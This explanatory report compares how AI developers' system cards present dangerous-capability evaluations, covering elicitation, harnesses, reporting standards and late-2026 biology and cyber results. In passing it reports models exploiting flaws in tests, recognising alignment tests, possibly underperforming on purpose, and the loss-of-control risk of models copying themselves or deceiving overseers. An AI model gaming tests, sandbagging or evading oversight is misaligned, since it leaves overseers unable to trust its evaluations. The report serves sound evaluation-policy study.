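# Comparing the dangerous-capability results that AI developers publish in their system cards

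## What system cards report, and what a fair comparison requires

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all publish them. The terms "model card", "model report" and "safety report" mean much the same thing. Part of each document covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological attack or hacking a power grid.

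Policymakers, journalists and researchers want to compare these results across companies, for instance to learn whether one firm's new model is better at hacking than a rival's. This is difficult because each developer chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and judges the results against danger levels it wrote itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), found little consistency even in which details of an evaluation system cards disclose.

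### From model card to system card

The format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal by researchers, most of them at Google. It recommended that every released model come with a one- or two-page record stating what the model was for, how its makers had measured it and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. The worry at the time was bias. Commercial face-recognition systems had worked badly for darker-skinned women, and the faults came to light only once the products were in use.

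Mitchell and colleagues designed the cards partly for comparison. If the cards became standard, they wrote, users could "compare and contrast different models in a well-informed way". They also saw that this would be difficult because machine learning had no standard stress tests or standard format for reporting them, whereas makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show performance under set test conditions.

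OpenAI appended a system card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and credited the model card as an influence in a footnote. The system card broadened the model card's scope to include usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and it covered weapons, hacking and other hazards as well as bias. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI examine the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. System cards have since grown longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, runs to 232 pages by the count of the blog kingjinsight.

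### Why developers test, and in which domains

Developers test models before release because many have made release depend on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that also tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Nine of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021.

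To set such a threshold, a developer identifies a way someone might cause mass harm and works out what a model would have to be able to do to make it possible. The developer then tests the model for those abilities. If the model has them, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The system card gives outsiders the evidence for this decision after the company has made it, and the evidence is not always clear. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

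Most of the testing falls into four domains. The three threats that METR found most often in the policies are biological weapons (many companies add chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. The fourth domain is loss of control, in which a model escapes or deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by copying itself to other servers. Companies' policies don't all cover the same domains. In the versions that METR surveyed in December 2025, Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation and misalignment along with the three common threats, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A system card may therefore omit a domain because the company's policy doesn't cover it, regardless of what the model can do.

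### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the simplest type of test. The model answers a fixed list of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and a program or an expert marks the answers. These tests are cheap to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge. Someone who can spot the error in a written laboratory protocol may still fail to carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line, and must use them to reach the goal. On a cyber range, which is a mock computer network, it must find a way in, move from machine to machine and reach a target. One task can take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can make the whole attempt fail.

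In red-teaming, people probe a model as an attacker would. OpenAI's recruits for GPT-4 included specialists in chemistry, nuclear risks and cybersecurity, who described what they could get the model to produce. This method can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write a test question about, but the results depend heavily on who does the probing. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries.

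A human uplift study comes closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. One group attempts a task with the model, and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search. Participants are often assigned at random, and the difference in performance between the groups is the uplift. Anthropic ran uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with novices. To get a comparable result, another developer would need the same task and the same sort of participants, with the same time and training.

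### What goes into a score

A score belongs to a model together with a setup, and several terms for the parts of that setup recur in every system card.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A simple form is letting the model check and revise its work before it submits an answer. If a model breaks into a server during a test, the tester knows it has that ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt might have changed the outcome. For this reason, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

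The harness is the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that on the company's own cyber ranges, the same model, GPT-5.5, scored better with a harness that used "compaction", a method of preserving important context during a long session, than with one that didn't.

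A budget limits the tokens (fragments of text the model reads and writes), attempts, time or money a model may use on a task, such as ten million tokens and three attempts. When a developer allows several attempts, it may report pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. In a capability test, they can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a refusal looks like a failure. Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse.

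A baseline is a score from people or earlier models with which a result is compared. A model's score of 55% on a question set suggests more expertise if biologists with doctorates average 50% than if first-year students do. Baselines also help show when a test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

### When two scores can be compared

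OpenAI calls a test of several models a "controlled comparison" if it keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. A fair comparison of dangerous capabilities also needs safeguards in the same state, the same baseline, and enough tasks and runs to tell a difference from noise.

For example, two hypothetical developers might each publish a score of 60% on identically named tests made up of hacking exercises.

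| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks | 40 | 30 (the developer dropped ten as faulty) |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10, with one success enough |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 5 million |
| Harness | command line | command line, notes file, automatic retries |
| Version tested | release version, with refusals | helpful-only |
| Baseline | previous model, 35% | student team, 75% |

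Model A solved 24 of 40 tasks and Model B solved 18 of 30, so both scored 60%. If the ten tasks missing from B's set were merely hard, and B would have failed them all, its score on the full set would be 45%.

The number of attempts matters more. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is about 60% when *p* is only 9%. Because real tasks differ in difficulty, B's published figure is consistent with a single-try success rate anywhere from 9%, if all the tasks are equally hard for B, to 60%, if B always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

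Refusals have the opposite effect, because they can make a model look less capable than it is. If eight of Model A's sixteen failures were refusals, its underlying ability could be as high as 80%. Nearly every difference in the table raises B's result relative to A's, so A is probably the more capable attacker, perhaps by a wide margin. Comparing each model with its own baseline suggests a third interpretation, that A is much more capable than its predecessor and B is still well behind a team of students.

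Scoring can differ even when everything in such a table matches, because testers have to decide what counts as a success. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers struck out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

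Two models' scores can also differ by chance. For a score of 60% on 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. Two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by more than 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that margin, since an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Repeated runs address a separate problem, which is that a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

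Reasonable testers disagree about whether to use the same harness for every model. An identical harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it may lack a feature that one of them needs, and so understate what that model could do for a determined attacker. Tuning a harness to each model comes closer to measuring the real danger, but the scores then also depend on the testers' skill. OpenAI proposes that evaluators label that kind of result a "system-to-system" comparison. It also suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible common harness for coding agents, though competitors might not consider it neutral.

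### What the law requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. The text is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its fullest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

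Each company carries out the assessments under its own framework, with its own thresholds. The legislature found that "standardized" reporting was necessary, but the reporting duties do not specify a test, budget, harness or baseline. They set the topics a report must cover and leave the measurements to the developer. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as the intended design, in which companies devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own transparency laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California has added standards for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits,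 assessments* (2026).

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for far more detail. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks. Companies that sign the code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These are most of the facts a reader would need to compare Models A and B fairly.

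The chapter also sets no common tests. It lists question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies only as examples of method. It requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage, but does not set a token budget or a harness. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without specifying what that means in practice.

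The full EU reports are also not public. The AI Office receives them without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Companies publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, after removing sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The European Commission's power to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office may therefore get enough detail to judge which developers' scores are comparable, while the public relies on the system cards.

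## Four views on whether results should be comparable

Evaluators, developers and their critics disagree about how to make published results easier to compare, and about how much that would help. Some want an outsider to give every model the same test. Others would push each model to its limit, even if that makes the scores harder to compare. People who write reporting standards would let developers choose their tests but standardize what they disclose. Some critics think the scores matter less than the reasoning a company builds on them. These views overlap in practice. For example, two people who helped write STREAM, the ChemBio reporting standard, work at METR, which gives models from many companies the same tasks.

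### One test for every model

When every model takes the same test under the same conditions, a large gap in scores most likely reflects differences between the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated as METR tests new models, uses this reasoning to place models from rival companies on a single scale, the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, applies the same idea to misuse and to misbehavior by AI agents. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs each new release on them and publishes every result, so developers cannot leave out unflattering ones.

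FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued for a "shared yardstick" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the company has improved but not how it compares with competitors. FAR.AI worries that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest model available. A developer that tests only its own models can't tell which model that is.

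A common test also has to stay the same, or its owner has to re-estimate earlier models' results when it changes. METR enlarged its task set and replaced its testing software in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Comparing a new model's score with GPT-5's old one would therefore have meant comparing results from two different tests.

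Even METR lets the harness differ between models, picking a suitable one for each by trying the model on a small, separate group of tasks before the main test. This is a concession to people who think testing every model under identical conditions can miss a danger.

### The strongest performance from each model

The argument for strong elicitation is that attackers have no reason to use a standard harness or stop at a tester's token limit, so a shared harness can understate the danger. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the evaluator is making a claim about capability.

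OpenAI accepts common tests for other purposes. Its May 2026 playbook distinguishes three claims an evaluator might want to support, each of which needs its own setup and evidence.

| Claim | Setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this kind of task when the setup brings out its best credible performance | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
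| Comparison: one model outperforms another under a shared setup | Fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with one harness or a standard set chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguards: the model's protections are sufficient against a given attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | The behavior tested, the safeguards switched on, the attack strategy and harness, and the budget |

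A capability claim is open-ended because a tester can always try harder. OpenAI says the ideal would be a harness built for each task and each system, but considers that impractical for now. It asks outside testers to at least run its models through Codex, its own coding agent. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget they can manage, they should describe the result as a lower bound.

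OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. Suppose a model breaks into a system once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20. Its success rate is 2%, but a break-in costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. In tests of safeguards, too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe an attack is, so the tester has to say which attacker the test represents.

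Even a well-elicited score needs checking. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it had recognized the run as a test of its alignment, which makes the good behavior harder to interpret. OpenAI wants reports to include this kind of evidence alongside the headline score.

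OpenAI's distinction helps explain why system cards are hard to compare. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold needs a capability claim, and most of the dangerous-capability results in system cards serve that decision. A reader who sets two companies' cards side by side is treating two capability claims as a comparison. Strong elicitation can make this problem worse, because a developer knows its own model best and may get better performance from it than a rival or outsider would.

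### Free choice of tests, standard disclosure

If test setups are going to differ, readers at least need to know how they differ. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Reporting standards would require developers to include that explanation.

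McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, the elicitation, the results, the baseline and the interpretation. A grader gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. The information has to be in the system card itself, even if the people who devised the test have published it elsewhere.

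The standard grades only the reporting. A company can score well with a badly flawed test if it discloses enough for an outsider to find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with medicine, where guidelines cover how researchers report a clinical trial but leave the choice of treatment to them. To prevent box-ticking, they avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, and preferred specific ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports on individual tests generally met far fewer of the criteria than the best current practice across companies.

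The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many universities and companies, doubts that another standard alone will be enough. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes fragmented reporting as a coordination problem. Forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have rarely caught on, so the coalition built a system that gathers published results and flags what is missing. It shows whether a reader could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources differ. It does not assign grades or set a pass mark.

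The coalition's records cover about 102,000 results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. Scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party. Several organizations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the coalition's 5% threshold in 94 of them. About 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

Companies also make different assumptions about the attacker. One may design its biology tests around a lone amateur and another around a trained team, and readers can't tell this from the scores. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a standard way of describing the attacker. Readers could then see where companies disagree about which attacker matters most, without the companies having to settle on one answer.

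Disclosure can show that two scores aren't comparable without making them comparable. A reader who knows that the hypothetical Model B had ten attempts at each task still can't work out its single-attempt score. Somebody would have to run the test again or get the record of each attempt.

### Why a score implies safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies left out the most important step. They published results, often strong ones, and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. Stein-Perlman asked companies to say how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which "should be easy." Stein-Perlman also wanted better elicitation and some way of holding companies to account, but acknowledged that these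 would take more resources.

Even perfectly comparable results wouldn't show whether a model is dangerous. If two models score 50% and 60% under identical conditions, a reader learns which is more capable, but both might be dangerous, or neither. A company that says its new model is weaker than a dangerous one hasn't shown that the new model is safe. Somebody still has to work out what a person could do with a model that gets a given score.

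What the explanation has to cover also changed during 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up by Stein-Perlman, distinguishes between showing that a system lacks dangerous abilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. Companies had relied on the first approach. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and argued that safeguards made them safe. Once a company has said this, a few more points on a virology test do little to change its argument. Readers then need to know whether the filters work and whether someone could steal the model, so a common test of safeguards may be more useful to them than a common test of capability.

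Other evaluators have made parts of this demand too. STREAM asks developers to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. METR reviews developers' risk assessments as well as testing their models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes evidence that no benchmark supplies, such as an analysis of whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected.

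Explanations are harder to compare than scores. Each company can write a persuasive case on its own terms, and a reader without inside knowledge may not notice what it leaves out.

### Where the views conflict

The four groups would respond differently to Model B's 60% on hacking exercises. METR would run B and its rivals on the same tasks. A tester following OpenAI's advice on capability claims would ask whether an attacker could improve on B's harness and budget and, if so, would give B a better harness and a larger budget. McCaslin and colleagues would want the developer to publish the number of attempts, which safeguards were on during the test, and the ten tasks it dropped. Stein-Perlman would ask why 60% is safe and what score would be unsafe.

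Most of these requests are compatible. A developer can disclose its test conditions and explain its reasoning no matter who runs the test, and it already has most of the information. The conflict is over the harness, because testers can't use the same one for every model and also tailor it to each. The usual compromise is to choose a few harnesses beforehand and test each model with the one that suits it best.

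Governments have moved towards a similar position. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It separates how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Under the guidance, marking should always be the same, but how strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on what the tester wants to learn, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. The guidance mainly covers question-and-answer tests with automatic marking, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agent tasks, where the harness matters most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also sees standardized settings as most useful for comparing models.

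Another conflict is practical and concerns who has time to run the evaluations. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every important release. A developer can test each of its models before release, with access that outsiders may not have.

### Objections to comparability

One objection is that the details readers need could help attackers. A full description of a biology test might reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, or how to get past them. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers withhold such details from the public but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would write a statement for the system card. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, redacts hazardous material from its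 reports and says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide a bad result. Brundage and co-authors from more than 20 organizations (2026) argue more broadly for auditors who check developers' safety claims using secure access to private information.

Attestation protects secrets better than it supports comparison. If one institute vouches for Anthropic's test and another for Google DeepMind's, a reader knows that an outsider has seen the details of each, but can't tell whether the tests match. The same body would have to examine both. But much of the information needed for a comparison isn't hazardous. The number of attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards reveal almost nothing about how to grow a pathogen. A company is more likely to withhold them as trade secrets, and OpenAI's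 list of recommended disclosures is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

A second worry is that developers will train their models to do well on any test that becomes important. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that the topics of METR's tasks were public and that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which the leading models had then reached. A developer could buy training data on those topics, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise its score. It might also raise its score by accident, since companies were already working hard on coding and cybersecurity. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper disputed parts of the post but agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution.

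Evaluators reply that they can keep the tasks secret. Gray Swan does so to keep them out of training data. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks that others have seen. It also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't target particular questions. Secrecy stops a model from memorizing answers, but a company can still train on the topic, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks for mistakes.

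Developers may also be tempted to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company gains little by looking good at bioweapons, and a low score can spare it the expense of stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues mention a closer parallel, Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner. A developer that wanted a low score would neglect elicitation rather than train to the test, which is a reason to have outsiders do at least some of the testing.

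The last objection is that the field is too young to settle on a measure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no general theory of measurement for AI comparable to those that other sciences use. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are, because one more point could mean a very large gain in ability or almost none. Automatic marking adds a bias towards whatever a machine can mark. Tests also quickly become too easy. METR staff wrote in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* that models were mastering fixed tests at an increasing rate, and METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

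Even companies that want a shared measure find it hard to choose one number, as an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and welcoming the idea of shared measures. But perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

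These are good reasons not to write a single test into law. They are weaker reasons against a reporting standard, because disclosure doesn't commit anyone to a particular measure. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. Evaluators can also replace a common test when it is no longer useful, as METR did, if they retest enough older models to keep old and new results comparable.

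### The facts that matter

The weight each view deserves depends partly on what the system cards contain. If companies already report many of the same tests, disclosing more about how they ran them could make a large share of their results comparable with little extra work. If their tests barely overlap, even full details of each setup would leave readers with almost nothing to compare, and an outsider would have to run the same tests on all the models.

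How much the setup affects scores matters just as much. If a better harness or a larger budget adds only a point or two, the choice between identical conditions and strong elicitation is minor, and published scores are a fair guide. If it adds more than the usual gap between rival models, a ranking drawn from system cards may mostly reflect how hard each company tried to get high scores from its model.

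Two companies' results may not be comparable even when they report a test under the same name, because one company may have dropped questions, changed the answer format or moved to a newer version. If such changes are common, the case for STREAM's detailed reporting is stronger, and any table that matches results by name alone is unsafe to use.

Finally, companies might mean the same thing by their danger thresholds. Readers could then compare the companies' verdicts even if they used different tests. For example, one company might conclude that its model has reached the level at which it could help a novice make a known pathogen, and another that its model hasn't. If the thresholds differ, or if companies don't say what score would cross them, two matching verdicts may describe very different models, and readers would need the explanations that Stein-Perlman asked for.

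## What the system cards of late 2026 report, side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results on at least three tests with the same names, but none of the three has been confirmed to use the same conditions at both companies. The companies' written conclusions are easier to compare than their scores, and some of the clearest figures come from outside testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the newest of the main documents, came out on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 dates from 22 September, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) from October, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from 7 April. Anthropic and xAI have since released newer models.

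### What each developer concluded

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's main conclusions. Both models reach the "High" level on OpenAI's scale for biology and chemistry, and the more severe "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra, but not Sol, also reaches High for AI self-improvement, which no model OpenAI released earlier had done.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think the model can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. The two companies reach broadly similar conclusions on biology.

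The system cards seem to disagree about cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the company's first Critical model, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws and work out new ways to exploit them in a range of well-defended systems. Anthropic reported no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop "novel offensive capabilities". The companies may mean different things by "new" and "novel", so these results may not show that OpenAI's models are far better at hacking. For example, exploiting an unknown flaw with a familiar technique could count as new under one definition but not under another.

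Anthropic's summary of its cyber tests compares Opus 5.5 only with other Claude models. Opus 5.5 equals or beats both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them. The two cards rank Anthropic's own models fairly clearly, but they provide no way to rank GPT-6.2 Astra against them.

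### Biology and chemistry

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests that were new to Turner. Two are OpenAI's own, which the company calls exploratory, and another came from Sequitur Research, an outside group. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model released in October, lists eight more conventional biology tests, including ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench and a virology test in which more than one answer can be right.

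In one of the eight tests, a model must predict the packaging of AAV capsids, the protein shells of a virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a test with the same name. The independent evaluator SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-6.2 Astra before release and published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Test | Who used it, and for which model | Task | Size, conditions or result |
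|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Estimate the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis | 21 unpublished results from seven academics |
| EUREKA-Bench | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Devise new computational methods for biology problems | Accuracy and novelty graded separately |
| Simulated lab automation | Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra | Modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results | No human steering during a run; no danger threshold yet |
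| AAV capsid packaging prediction | OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6; Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Predict the packaging of viral shells | Anthropic counts it as evidence on novel weapons |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Answer hard questions about virology | SecureBio: about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6% |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 69.8% with no biological safeguards |

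The VCT figure is the easiest to interpret because SecureBio explains how it calculated the score. The testers switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, and excluded any question the model refused. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 48 right and refuses the other 20, its corrected score is 60%, although a user would have received only 48 correct answers.

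SecureBio's chart of VCT scores is also the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two companies' autumn models. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored similarly, also at the top of the chart. Each score is based on at least ten runs. The two models are about equally capable on this test. A reader could not have learned this by comparing the verdicts "High" and "CB-1", Anthropic's label for help with known weapons.

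GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on VCT and by a modest margin on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. Mowshowitz found a similar pattern in OpenAI's own results, with a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for Critical. He worried that the model might have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. Google's report has a section on this possibility in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

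SecureBio's test of screening evasion shows why a table should record the state of the safeguards. The first variant with classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models in the same state had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The 69.8% result comes from a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards. All these variants shared the same underlying model, which could do most of the task, but a tester given only the updated variant would have recorded no successes.

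OpenAI and Anthropic also report a similar weakness. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra using short, open-ended prompts. The experts concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged Mythos 5 too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. Opus 5.5 has not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold.

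The agreement is encouraging but limited. OpenAI's experts imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could supply its own ideas and use the model for the rest of the work. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The test has five tiers of difficulty, and the top tier requires a model to run arbitrary code on the target. According to gentic.news, Claude Mythos scored 9.9 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 scored 5.5.

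Mythos gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, so a developer could report its performance as 51% of flaws fully exploited or as 62% of points. The Mythos run cost $36,428 for 122 attempts, or about $299 each, and the GPT-5.5 run cost $3,075 for 123 attempts, or about $25 each. An attacker could make roughly twelve attempts with GPT-5.5 for the price of one with Mythos.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the software flaws used in the test during training, so it also ran an internal version with 20 V8 flaws. It tested the model with the access it gives approved users through its Daybreak Blue program, so the score does not describe what an ordinary customer could do. The perfect score also means ExploitBench is now saturated.

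Models still have room to improve on two other tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* give scores for several models. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a mock company network called Zero Energy, which it describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

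| Test | Model | Result | Source and known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos | 9.9 of 16 points | gentic.news; 122 attempts, $36,428 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | 5.5 of 16 points | gentic.news; 123 attempts, $3,075 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | OpenAI; access for approved users |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Android Central |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
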